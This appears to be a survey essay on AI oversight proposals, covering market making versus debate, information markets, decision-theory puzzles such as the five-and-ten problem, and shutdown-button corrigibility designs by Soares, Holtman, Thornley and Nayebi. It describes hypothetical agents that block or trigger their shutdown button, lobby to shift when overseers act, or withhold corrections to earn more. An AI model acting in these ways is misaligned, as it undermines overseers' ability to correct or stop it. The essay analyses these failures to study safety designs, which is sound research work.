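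Suppose a fifth of all programs are flawed and the adversary finds the bad input in 60% of the flawed ones. When it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw is 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9%. A human who knew the adversary's record would be 91% confident that the program is clean, and a good predictor would output 91%. That is sensible for bounded reasoners, but after hearing every relevant argument she would be at 0% or 100%. If she instead treats the adversary's failure to find a bad input as proof that the program is clean, the predictor will output 100%, because its task is to predict her.

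A second idealisation is that a person who has heard all the arguments will be right. Hubinger accepts that there may be "deceptive equilibria", in which false arguments convince the person more than true ones. The person may also need far longer to think than training allows. In the discussion of the proposal, one reader asked what would happen if somebody had asked an educated person in 1690 "Is liberal democracy a good idea?", a question people have argued about for centuries and still haven't settled. A predictor trained on questions that people settle in an hour might report what the person would think after an hour. Hubinger replied that this depends on facts about neural networks that nobody really knows.

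It is also unclear whether training would reach a stable price. Suppose 60 of 100 coins show heads, and the human can look at only one coin at a time. She counts the heads she has seen and assumes that half the remaining coins are heads. If the predictor always predicted 60, the adversary would earn nothing. By revealing coins at random and sometimes revealing nothing, the adversary stays unpredictable and earns something at each step. Hubinger answered that an adversary that accounts for its effect on the predictor's training is not short-sighted in the required sense. The critic doubted that the training procedure would rule out such adversaries.

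Even ideal traders can settle on a price that leaves out what they know. Suppose a program fails if exactly one of two switches is on, and a security pays $1 if it fails. Each of two traders sees one switch, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Whatever a trader sees, she puts the chance of failure at 50%, so the price stays at 50 cents although together they know the answer. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) shows that markets reliably bring out the traders' combined information if and only if the securities are "separable", which this one is not. Ueda (2020), in *Common knowledge equilibrium of Boolean securities in distributed information market*, recounts that a market with yes-or-no payoffs is right for all starting beliefs only if the payoff depends on whether a weighted count of the facts passes some threshold. In an example from *Information Aggregation with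 Costly Information Acquisition* (2024), two traders agree on a value of 1.5 and stop, although both know that the true value is a whole number.

In market making, one adversary can know about both switches, but it could still get stuck if each message can hold only one fact. The first fact alone may not change the prediction, so a short-sighted adversary would have no reason to send it. The price would then be stable even though two more messages would change it.

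### The dispute over its power

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that market making is much weaker than debate, because it reaches only NP while debate reaches PSPACE. A debate judge only has to tell which of two arguments is better, but the human in market making has to reach the right conclusion herself.

Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers and each argument can add only two. In a debate, Alice and Bob can halve the list repeatedly, as they did when counting bad inputs, until they reach a single disputed number after ten splits. In market making, the human has no reason to trust a claim about the sum of half the list, so the transcript must contain all 1,023 additions.

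Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the predictor's answers to other questions. The adversary could then say that the total is z because the predictor gives x for the first half and y for the second, and x + y = z. The human only has to check one addition. Suppose she accepts only arguments of this form, and reads the number herself when there is only one. Then a predictor whose answers no argument can change must be right about single numbers, and therefore about pairs, then fours, and so on up to the whole list.

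In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, also from 2020, Hubinger extended the proof from sums to the steps of any computation that finishes in exponential time. A version with pointers, which let the human refer to texts too long for her to read, goes further still. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, lists what each proposal can do at least. (HCH is an idealised hierarchy of people who answer one another's questions.)

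| Proposal | Class | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory |
| Market making | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | Solutions checkable in exponential time |
| Market making with pointers | R | Everything a program can decide |

These results concern a perfectly trained predictor. The human's own reasoning takes polynomial time, but she can consult the predictor whenever she likes. Hubinger points out that the answers would be correct if training reached its optimum, but that she could not necessarily verify them.

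The original critic objected to this trust. During training, the predictor is often wrong, but the person marking arguments would treat its answers as right. The adversary could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's answer that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that by citing its answer that 8 − 5 = 2. With larger numbers, she could check the algebra at each step and still miss the error. Another commenter replied that, when adding lists of numbers, she should trust the predictor more on shorter lists, so that correct answers would gradually spread to longer ones. Both agreed that many questions have no obvious order from simple to hard.

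Small errors also accumulate. If the predictor gets each of the 1,023 additions right 99% of the time, independently, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 29,000. Hubinger's reply therefore makes the method work in principle, but it shifts the assumption of omniscience from the adversary's arguments to the predictor's answers.

A comment on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argues that if physical machines can solve only problems in P, and PSPACE contains harder ones, then no real system can play the optimal strategies that these proofs describe. Safety arguments that rely on those strategies would then not establish that a real system is safe. Another commenter replied that knowing what a method would do at its optimum is still useful, much as engineers prefer learning algorithms with proofs of convergence. This is a reason to prefer market making to a method that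 fails even at its optimum, but not a reason to trust a particular answer from a partly trained predictor.

### Paying for corrections

In market making, the reward for an argument depends on how far it moves the prediction. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a seller of information earns money for its immediate effect. Suppose a buyer gives an event a probability of 0.1. One fact would raise her forecast to 0.4, but a second fact, which puts the first in context, would bring it back down to 0.2. The event might be that a program fails in service, the first fact that it crashed in a test, and the second that the test machine had faulty memory.

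The buyer's forecast earns the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happens. If she moves her forecast from 0.1 to p, she estimates her gain as p × ln(p/0.1) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.9). This is 0.31 if she learns the first fact alone but 0.04 if she learns both. A seller who knows both facts will therefore not mention the faulty memory.

Their remedy for AI training is to wait. Copies of the same AI add information in turn until no copy expects to gain by adding more. The buyer then looks back and values each contribution by everything she has learned. In the example, her final forecast is 0.2, so she now considers the move from 0.1 to 0.4 a mistake:

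| What the first seller reveals | Payment for immediate effect | Payment once all the information is in |
|---|---|---|
| The first fact only | 0.31 | −0.05, if a second seller corrects it |
| Both facts | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The second seller would earn 0.09 for supplying the correction, so the first seller does better to reveal both facts at once. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium the first copy offers information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the others offer none. They describe the mechanism as generalising market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts.

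For ordinary markets, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different scheme. A buyer cannot judge information before seeing it, and once she has seen it she has no need to pay. Earlier work had a language model inspect the information on her behalf. Their version lets that model buy further information to help it decide, and have another model inspect that information first, with this nesting limited to a fixed depth. The model must keep what it buys for all later decisions. Otherwise, a buyer who learns that legumes are toxic might use the fact that boiling removes the toxins only to judge that warning, and then ignore that fact when choosing her meal. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a Bayesian buyer who has not yet seen the offers would expect to do at least as well with their protocol as with any protocol in which each decision uses only the information bought for it.

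Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the training mechanism has limits. Suppose one cheap fact favours the better of two actions, a second cheap fact seems to refute it, and a third would restore it but costs 100 to provide. The AI will not offer the first fact, because a rival copy would refute it and defending it would cost too much, so the buyer keeps to the worse action. They hope to prove that the buyer's loss never exceeds some measure of this "cost of defense", but have not yet done so. The copies might also collude if the number of turns were fixed in advance.

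### A correction the buyer could have deduced

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh do not discuss a further limit of the model, which follows from their definitions. Their buyer is a Bayesian who shares a common prior with the sellers. In their example, once she knows the first fact, she gives the second a probability of one third. The second fact is a real possibility, but she cannot confirm it without more evidence.

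Now suppose the first fact is the program's source code. The code contains a suspicious branch, which raises the buyer's forecast of failure to 0.4. The correction is that the branch can never run, because it requires two conditions that cannot both hold. This follows from the code, so a coherent buyer who has read the code must already give it a probability of 1. Her forecast would then go directly to 0.2, without the step from 0.4 to 0.2 that the example depends on, and the correction would be worth nothing to her.

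The theorems therefore cover a buyer who lacks evidence, but not one who has the evidence and fails to work out what follows from it. An AI that had the same evidence as this buyer and only reasoned better would have nothing to sell her. The mechanism's stated goal is to find out what she would do "if she were as smart as the AI", but in the model this can only mean as well informed as the AI.

Part of the proposal still works for a bounded buyer. The payments in the table depend only on her forecasts of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, so she can calculate them whether the correction was a fact or a deduction. A copy that pointed out the impossible branch would still earn 0.09. But the mechanism would pay just as much for a false deduction that she believed, unless a later copy refuted it. Whether she should expect to gain from listening therefore depends on whether she has good reason to trust how arguments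 change her mind, as in Skyrms's condition.

### The cost of prices that agree with one another

A single price can be wrong without contradicting anything. When a market covers many related statements, its prices also need to be consistent with each other, like the probabilities of a coherent Bayesian. Racetrack odds are often inconsistent, because a large bet on a horse to win does not directly change the odds that it finishes in the top two, although logically it should.

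Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule keeps all the prices consistent automatically. Let q(w) be the number of tickets sold that pay out if outcome w occurs, and let b set how slowly prices respond to trades. Then:

Price of outcome w = exp(q(w)/b) / (sum over all outcomes v of exp(q(v)/b))

A US presidential election with two parties and fifty states has 2^50 outcomes, so the sum has about 10^15 terms. A shortcut is unlikely, because Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that computing these prices is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. The problem is #P-hard even if traders can bet only on statements such as "horse A finishes third" or "horse A beats horse B".

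*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for another pricing rule, by showing how prices can be used to count solutions. Suppose traders buy the same large number of tickets on every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "this event or that one". The outcomes that satisfy the whole list then share almost all the probability equally. If there are eight such outcomes, a ticket on any one of them costs just under an eighth of a dollar, and dividing a dollar by that price and rounding down gives eight. A market maker that could quote coherent prices quickly could therefore count solutions quickly. Counting the bad inputs of a program is a problem of the same kind.

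Pricing is manageable in some special cases. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock, 2012) identifies the bets that preserve a simple network of dependencies between events, for which prices are easier to update. Papireddygari and colleagues can approximate prices for bets on which interval a number will fall into. These methods work by restricting what people can bet on, which is a serious drawback if the aim is to price any question an overseer might ask.

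Real markets contain inconsistent prices that traders can find. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders on the prediction market Polymarket made about $40 million from such prices in the year to April 2025. Some opportunities were simple, such as prices within one market that did not add up to a dollar. Others required reasoning across markets, such as noticing that "Team A wins by at least two goals" implies "Team A wins". Because the number of comparisons needed for a full search grows exponentially, the researchers used topics, dates and a language model to narrow it down. Their total therefore does not measure how many harder contradictions remained.

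Cotton (2026), in *Non-Convex Market Makers*, proposes a standard of coherence that allows for this. Prices are accessibly coherent for a group of traders if none of their search methods can be expected to find a guaranteed profit worth more than the search costs, after fees. The same prices may be coherent for people and incoherent for an AI with more computing power. Cotton leaves open how to work out which prices qualify, even for traders limited to polynomial time. (A logical inductor applies a related idea to bets on mathematical statements.)

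### Bets that nobody can settle

A prediction market normally pays out when the answer becomes known. The answers to the questions that matter most for oversight may never become known, so markets on those questions need another way to settle.

One idea is to bet on a finite portion of the claim and keep extending that portion. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, give a case where this fails. The statement "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it is true of the numbers up to any limit. They also prove that for sufficiently complex statements, no computable payment rule converges to a dollar when the statement is true and to nothing when it is false.

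They propose letting traders play a game instead. The holder of a ticket on "there is an x with property P" can exchange it for a ticket on specific values of x. The holder of a ticket on "every x has property P" must exchange it for a ticket on values that an opponent picks. The exchanges continue until the remaining claim is simple enough to check. The price of the original ticket is what traders will pay to play. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that traders in this game lack the standard prediction-market incentive to bet until the price equals their probability for the statement.

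A ticket on "every input to the program is safe" requires its holder to bet on the safety of whichever input an opponent chooses. If a one-way function hides the bad input, the opponent will almost certainly pick a safe one, so the ticket will trade near a dollar even though the claim is false. The price measures whether anyone can find a counterexample. An overseer could still use that information, as long as she did not treat the price as the probability that the program is safe on every input.

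Another approach is to pay forecasters according to one another's forecasts. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which people report probabilities in turn, with a fixed chance that the market closes after each report. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid according to how much better their report predicts the final one than the previous report did. Because the last forecaster has seen all the earlier reports, her forecast can stand in for the truth, and honest reporting is an equilibrium.

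The proof assumes fully rational Bayesians with a common prior, whose private signals are independent given the true answer. Unlike them, real forecasters can all overlook the same deduction, in which case the last one will confirm the mistake and the market will pay them for it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) also casts doubt on ordinary markets that settle at their own final price, likening them to a bubble with no fundamental value. The paper discusses a market that correctly predicted 75% of the replications of scientific studies. The organisers settled the bets at the final prices because the replications took too long, but the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so their success is not evidence that settling at the final price works.

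In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose settling bets with evidence that traders submit. In their main example, traders bet on which of two language models is better at some task, and each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. A language model checks the submissions, and traders can stake money to dispute its decisions. Once enough evidence has come in, the market picks a winner at random, with odds that favour the side with more support. Hossain and colleagues prove that traders can gain very little by misreporting their beliefs or holding evidence back.

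This rule suits questions about average performance but not the claim that a program has no bad input. Suppose traders submit 1,000 test runs, of which 999 are clean and one exposes a flaw. That single run proves that the program is flawed, yet the market would usually settle on "clean" unless the odds depend only weakly on the evidence. The market's designers could add a special rule that one verified failure decides the question. Even then, if no trader could find the flaw, every submitted run would be clean and the market would settle on "clean".

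## Decision-theoretic designs: agents that work out every consequence

The proposals so far depend on people, rival AIs or traders to expose flaws in an AI's work. Other designers try to define an AI precisely enough to prove how it would behave. They start from a theory of ideal choice and specify what the agent should maximise. In their proofs, they usually assume that the agent has worked out every consequence of what it knows, which can include its own next choice.

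### Deriving behaviour in advance

In standard decision theory, an agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

Expected utility of a = sum over outcomes o of P(o if the agent does a) × U(o)

If an agent provably maximises a known utility function U, its designers can work out on paper whether it would ever resist being switched off. Testing can't settle this, because a more capable AI may have options it lacked in the tests. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that developers can stop and repair today's systems, but a sufficiently capable AI might be able to prevent this. They therefore want to know such an AI's incentives before anyone builds it.

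The best-known ideal agent is AIXI, which no computer could run. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with short descriptions, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes it as the most intelligent agent possible under one formal definition of intelligence.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) defend studying such agents because a model that nobody could run may still explain something that matters for practical programs. But they accept that what makes a model impractical sometimes also makes it too different from the thing it is meant to explain.

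### Two bets

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes two bets that standard theory cannot handle. In the first, the agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π. As with Savage's remote digit, the theory prescribes only computing the digit and taking the better option. At a billion billion steps a second, 10^100 steps would take about 3 × 10^74 years.

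An agent that cannot predict the digit should presumably value it at 0.5 and take the 0.6, but standard theory counts that valuation as incoherent. This matters to a designer because a proof that an agent maximises expected utility implies that it will take whichever option is really better. A real agent's choice will depend on how it treats computations it cannot finish, which the proof does not cover.

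The second bet is the Simplified Adversarial Offer. One option pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, chooses the first option, and otherwise pays 0. Suppose the agent chooses deterministically and knows what each option is worth. If it is going to take the sure 1/2, the other option is worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it is going to take the other option, that option is worth 0, so it should take the 1/2. Neither choice is consistent with what the agent knows, so no agent can follow the standard theory here. (A bounded agent can learn to settle for the 1/2.)

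Oesterheld and colleagues call this example extreme and unrealistic, but point out that games between rational agents have the same features. Each player reasons about what the other will choose and may want to prove the other's prediction wrong. Safety testing could create a similar loop if developers ran a copy of an AI and then changed the real situation in response to what the copy did.

### Taking five dollars when ten are on offer

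An agent that knows its own choice can run into trouble even when nobody is trying to outwit it. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant describe, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If it is logically omniscient and knows its own code, it knows which bill it will take. If it will take the $10, it gives taking the $5 a probability of zero, so calculating what it would get by taking the $5 means dividing zero by zero.

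An agent could avoid the division by reasoning with proofs instead:

1. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y".
2. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5.
3. Otherwise it takes the $10.

The agent will take the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though its design looks safe. This is because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

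Suppose P is provable. The agent will find a proof and take the $5. The first half of P is true because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. The second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent does not take the $10. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

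Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Knowing that a statement would be true if it were provable is ordinarily no reason to believe it, but by Löb's theorem, a proof of that conditional yields a proof of the statement itself. More computing power makes this particular agent do worse, because it would have taken the $10 by default after a short search.

The problem can also arise without the default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that searches for proofs about what taking each bill leads to, starting with the shortest. This agent gets the simple version right. But if a more complicated program produces the same pay-offs, the genuine proof becomes longer while the spurious one hardly changes in length, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

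One remedy is for the agent to take a different action from the one it proves it will take. If it proves that it will take the $5, it takes the $10, so a sound proof system cannot contain a proof that it takes the $5. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains why an agent needs such a rule. If an agent is known to do whatever it proves it will do, Löb's theorem implies that there is a proof it will take any given action, and an adversary could show it the proof for a harmful one.

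Adding uncertainty about the agent's own actions does not always help. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect turning right to go badly because it expects to do so only when it is malfunctioning. Designers could instead make the agent occasionally try each action at moments it cannot predict. Demski and Garrabrant say this works in many cases, but a rare, unpredictable action may have different consequences from a habitual one. For example, a security guard might get away with stealing once at random, but an employer who can judge character would never hire a habitual thief.

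The logic of knowledge that implies omniscience has a similar problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that axiom K and the rule of generalisation, together with the principle that agents know what they know, lead to Löb's theorem once agents can reason about statements that refer to themselves. In the standard logic of knowledge, an agent knows only true statements, and it knows this about itself. By Löb's theorem, it would know every statement, including false ones. The paper proposes weaker logics that avoid this contradiction.

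### What would follow from a different output

The five-and-ten agent needs a sound way to work out what would happen if it took the other bill. Functional decision theory is built around this question. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results.

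Suppose an agent and its exact copy are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent using causal decision theory considers only what its own act causes, so it defects, which adds $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An agent using functional decision theory reasons that one function determines both choices, so either both cooperate or both defect. It cooperates because $1,000,000 is more than $1,000.

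Yudkowsky and Soares argue that functional agents do better across a wide range of dilemmas and do not need to bind themselves in advance. A causal agent would want to rewrite itself to stop following causal decision theory in future dilemmas, which they consider a strong point against that theory. They also say a functional agent never expects to lose by learning something, which is not true of agents that follow evidential decision theories such as Jeffrey's.

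Updateless decision theory goes further by having an agent follow the policy that its earlier self would have chosen before observing anything. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice receives a high or low card, each equally likely, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, her best move at that moment is to show it, which costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so each high card will cost her $1 and her average loss will be 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50% every time and she loses only 25 cents, so an updateless Alice keeps even a low card hidden.

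An agent that chooses its policy in advance must foresee every possible situation. Ten yes-or-no observations can turn out in 1,024 ways, so an agent that then chooses between two actions has 2^1,024 policies to compare. An ideal Bayesian could do this because its starting probabilities cover everything that might happen. Demski and Garrabrant object that a real agent sometimes thinks of possibilities that its earlier self had not considered.

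Both theories also require the agent to suppose that a computation gives an output it does not in fact give. If the function in the copying example outputs "cooperate", it does so by logical necessity, and an output of "defect" is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 equalling anything but 7,336. In standard logic, every conditional that starts from an impossible supposition is true, which misled the five-and-ten agent. Probabilities conditional on the supposition are undefined, because calculating them means dividing zero by zero. The agent also can't consider a possible world in which the supposition is true, because none exists.

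An agent that could tolerate the contradiction would still need to know what else to change. If its function gave a different output, an exact copy would too, but it is unclear whether a rough simulation or another agent that reasons similarly would. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that an agent's "logical control" over another system should be weaker the less that system resembles it, but they do not know how to calculate this. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an agent that asks what would happen if it used a different function altogether. This doesn't help, because the agent would still have to work out what everyone predicting its real function would then predict.

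Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they cannot define the operation their theory needs. Their formula instead takes as input a graph showing which facts depend on which computations. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to infer a graph of causes from observation and experiment, but there is no comparable method for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of such a method perhaps the largest open problem in their theory.

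They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, and they expect bounded versions of the rival theories to have similar strengths and weaknesses to the ideal versions. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may be contradictory, and people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them.

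The comparison with mathematicians works better for bounded agents than for ideal ones. A mathematician can explore both answers to an open question because she doesn't know which is impossible, whereas an omniscient agent knows from the start. But as Demski and Garrabrant put it, "rejecting logical omniscience doesn't eliminate the issue", since an agent with limited computing power may still predict its own choice before making it.

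### Balancing the two sides of the shutdown button

The designs that deal most directly with safety are about shutdown. Soares and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it. Their test case is an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, but it should not cause or prevent the press. Any successors it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

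Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making an AI indifferent to whether people use their means of stopping it. Soares and colleagues worked this out in a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its utility is its normal utility if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, its utility is a score for shutting down properly plus this correction:

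f(a) = expected normal utility if the button is not pressed − expected shutdown score if it is pressed

The agent therefore has to compute the exact difference between its expected utilities from normal operation and from shutdown. If it expects 100 from normal operation and 5 from shutdown, a correction of 95 is added to the shutdown case. Both cases are then worth 100, so the agent gains nothing by interfering with the button.

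If the correction is 94 and the chance of a press is 50%, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 99 = 99.5. Blocking it is worth 100 minus the utility the agent loses by blocking, so the agent will block it if that loss is less than 0.5. If the correction is 96, the agent will instead give up as much as 0.5 to get somebody to press the button. Soares and colleagues note that a value near the right one may be enough when manipulation loses the agent a lot of utility, but that it must get closer as this loss shrinks. A more capable agent would probably find ways to manipulate people with a smaller loss, so it would need a more accurate correction.

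An error in the agent's estimate of normal utility doesn't matter if the agent uses the same estimate in the correction and in its planning, because the two cases still balance. They stop balancing if the estimates diverge, for example if the agent computes the correction, then thinks for longer and discovers a plan worth 110. A logically omniscient agent never makes such a discovery, but a bounded agent must keep updating the correction as it thinks.

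Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated how delicate this balance is. An agent runs a factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. After six steps, people will press a button that makes petrol cars worth −2. The agent can give up a tenth of a step's production to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman first tried to remove the incentive to lobby by manually changing what an electric car earns after the press. Of the seven values tested, only 2.0 stopped the lobbying. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

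When the agent computed the correction itself, it did not lobby at any level of lobbying power shown. But Holtman had made it all-knowing by letting it predict the future with a copy of the program that ran its world. Even this agent pressed or disabled the button when doing so raised car production in that step by 1%. To prevent this, Holtman proposes building the button so that tampering with it always has some downside for the agent.

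Exact calculation doesn't solve every problem with indifference. Soares and colleagues prove that their agent won't give up any utility, however little, to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button. The agent also has a reason to arrange for the button to be pressed when it gets bad news. Suppose a coin landing heads is worth 10 to it and tails is worth 0. If it just watches the coin, it expects 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so it expects 10 from normal operation. The indifference correction then makes the shutdown case worth 10 as well. Soares and colleagues suggest that using counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities might fix this, but the design would then depend on a theory of counterfactuals too.

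According to Holtman, the problem with successors arises partly from a model that places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it. Holtman's own design provably meets all five requirements in a large class of simulated worlds, but a later paper by Holtman describes a case where the agent remains less corrigible than one would like.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences instead of a balance. The agent would have preferences between outcomes only when it shuts down at the same time in both. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. Somebody indifferent between two jobs would choose either one if it came with an extra dollar, but somebody who lacks a preference between them might still be undecided. A small error in value therefore doesn't immediately give the agent a reason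 to influence the button.

The agent also needs a rule for uncertain cases. It rejects an option if another is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. Suppose these are its expected utilities:

| | Shutdown at noon | Shutdown at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 |
| Block the button | 9 | 19 |

If leaving the button alone makes the two times equally likely and blocking it guarantees midnight, an ordinary maximiser blocks it, because blocking has an expected value of 19 and leaving it alone has 15. Thornley's agent instead compares the options within each column and rejects blocking.

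The agent must correctly judge which option is better at each shutdown time. This is easier than computing an exact balance, because an error smaller than the agent's loss from blocking does not change the comparison. But if the agent overestimates the 19 as 21, neither option is better in both columns, and the rule no longer forbids blocking. One wrong comparison is enough to cause this, and with 1,000 possible shutdown times and an independent 0.1% chance of error at each, the chance of at least one error is about 63%. Even without errors, the guarantee fails if blocking the button brings a real benefit at some shutdown time, as in Holtman's factory.

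### Safety goals that outweigh the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) allows for approximation in its theorems. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, no gain on the task can make up for lying or acting without approval. Unlike the AI in the off-switch game, Nayebi's agent always waits for the human, however poor her judgement, because waiting earns the largest reward.

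The agent must compute the weighted sum exactly and choose the best plan. When it does neither perfectly, Nayebi proves this limit for a single round:

P(failure) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

The agent fails if it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes an avoidable irreversible effect. C is 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃, where the Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. If each margin is 10, C is 0.3, and with a planning error of 0.02 and a model error of 0.02, the chance of failure is at most 3%. Halving both errors halves this limit.

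This loss is much more gradual than in utility indifference, but the requirement on "model error" is strict. In the paper's abstract, Nayebi describes scores learned to a given mean-squared error, while the theorem needs a limit on the error in every possible history. Suppose the score for irreversible effects has a weight of 12, and the learned version rates one disastrous action as harmless when its true score is −1. The model error is then at least 12, so the limit on the chance of failure exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A program with one bad input could cause such an error even if the average error were small.

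The truthfulness score raises the same difficulty. The agent earns it only if everything it says is true of the world and of what it has observed. It can safely say "this program is clean" only if it knows that the program is clean. A bounded agent can keep the score by saying only what it has verified, but it then helps its overseer less.

Over several rounds, the limit still grows in proportion to the errors, but exponentially with the number of rounds. With a discount factor γ of 0.3, it is 176 times the first-round limit after five rounds and about 73,000 times after ten. A first-round limit of 0.01% therefore becomes 1.8% after five rounds and exceeds 100% after ten, so it no longer guarantees anything. Adjusting the weights can be enough only if γ is below one third, so that the agent gives a reward five rounds away less than 0.5% of its full weight. For more patient agents, Nayebi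 relies on capping the rewards.

A commenter on Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, raised a related worry that an agent with strictly ranked goals will in practice attend only to the first, unless it is certain how its actions affect that goal. Nayebi replied that the safety scores test only a single step, so the agent can satisfy the first one just by waiting, without predicting the future. The commenter agreed that the mathematics works, but thought the challenge was to make a real AI short-sighted in this way about safety but not about its task.

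Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, since this would solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program ever stops). For a fixed number of steps, Nayebi claims that a fast randomised test can decide whether the probability of a violation is zero. This claim is hard to reconcile with the program with one bad input. If its inputs arrive at random, the probability of a violation is 1 in 1.1 trillion. A fast test that could always distinguish such small probabilities from zero would imply that RP = NP, which is unlikely.

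Corrigibility alone does not make the agent beneficial. In Nayebi's example, a human approves everything, and a perfectly corrigible agent does harm every time. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi assumes a vigilant human, who stops the agent whenever the plan's expected value, given what she has seen and what the agent has told her, is lower than the value of shutting down. If she has seen the flawed program's code, this expected value already reflects the flaw, so she has to find the flaw to be vigilant.

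## Theories of rational belief and choice without omniscience

Nayebi's definition of vigilance sets a standard that no real overseer can meet. One response is to keep this ideal and hope that real people come close to it. Another is to replace it with a standard of rationality that a bounded reasoner can meet. Under such a standard, an overseer could be fully rational in assigning a 20% chance that a program has a flaw, even though the code already determines whether it does. Logical induction provides a standard of this kind for beliefs, and the theory of bounded rational inductive agents provides one for choices.

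### Which bookmakers count

In the betting argument for coherence, only an omniscient reasoner is safe, because a bookmaker needs just one logical fact that she has missed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, weaken the test by counting only bookmakers that a computer could run efficiently. Their theory has four parts:

1. A theorem prover works slowly through the consequences of some axioms. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
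2. Every day, a market quotes a price between $0 and $1 for every logical sentence, including those the prover has not reached. A ticket pays $1 if its sentence is true. The prices are the reasoner's probabilities.
3. Traders are programs that read the prices to date and decide how many tickets to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n is at most some fixed power of n.
4. A trader's tickets have a range of possible values, one for each way of labelling sentences true or false that fits what the prover has listed so far. The trader exploits the market if the lowest of these values never falls below some fixed limit over time while the highest grows without limit.

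The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market. Any market that meets it is a logical inductor.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the prover lists the sentence on day 11, the trader has risked $5 by then, and the trader gains 50 cents on every ticket. After 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead, and its gains have no limit, so this market is not a logical inductor.

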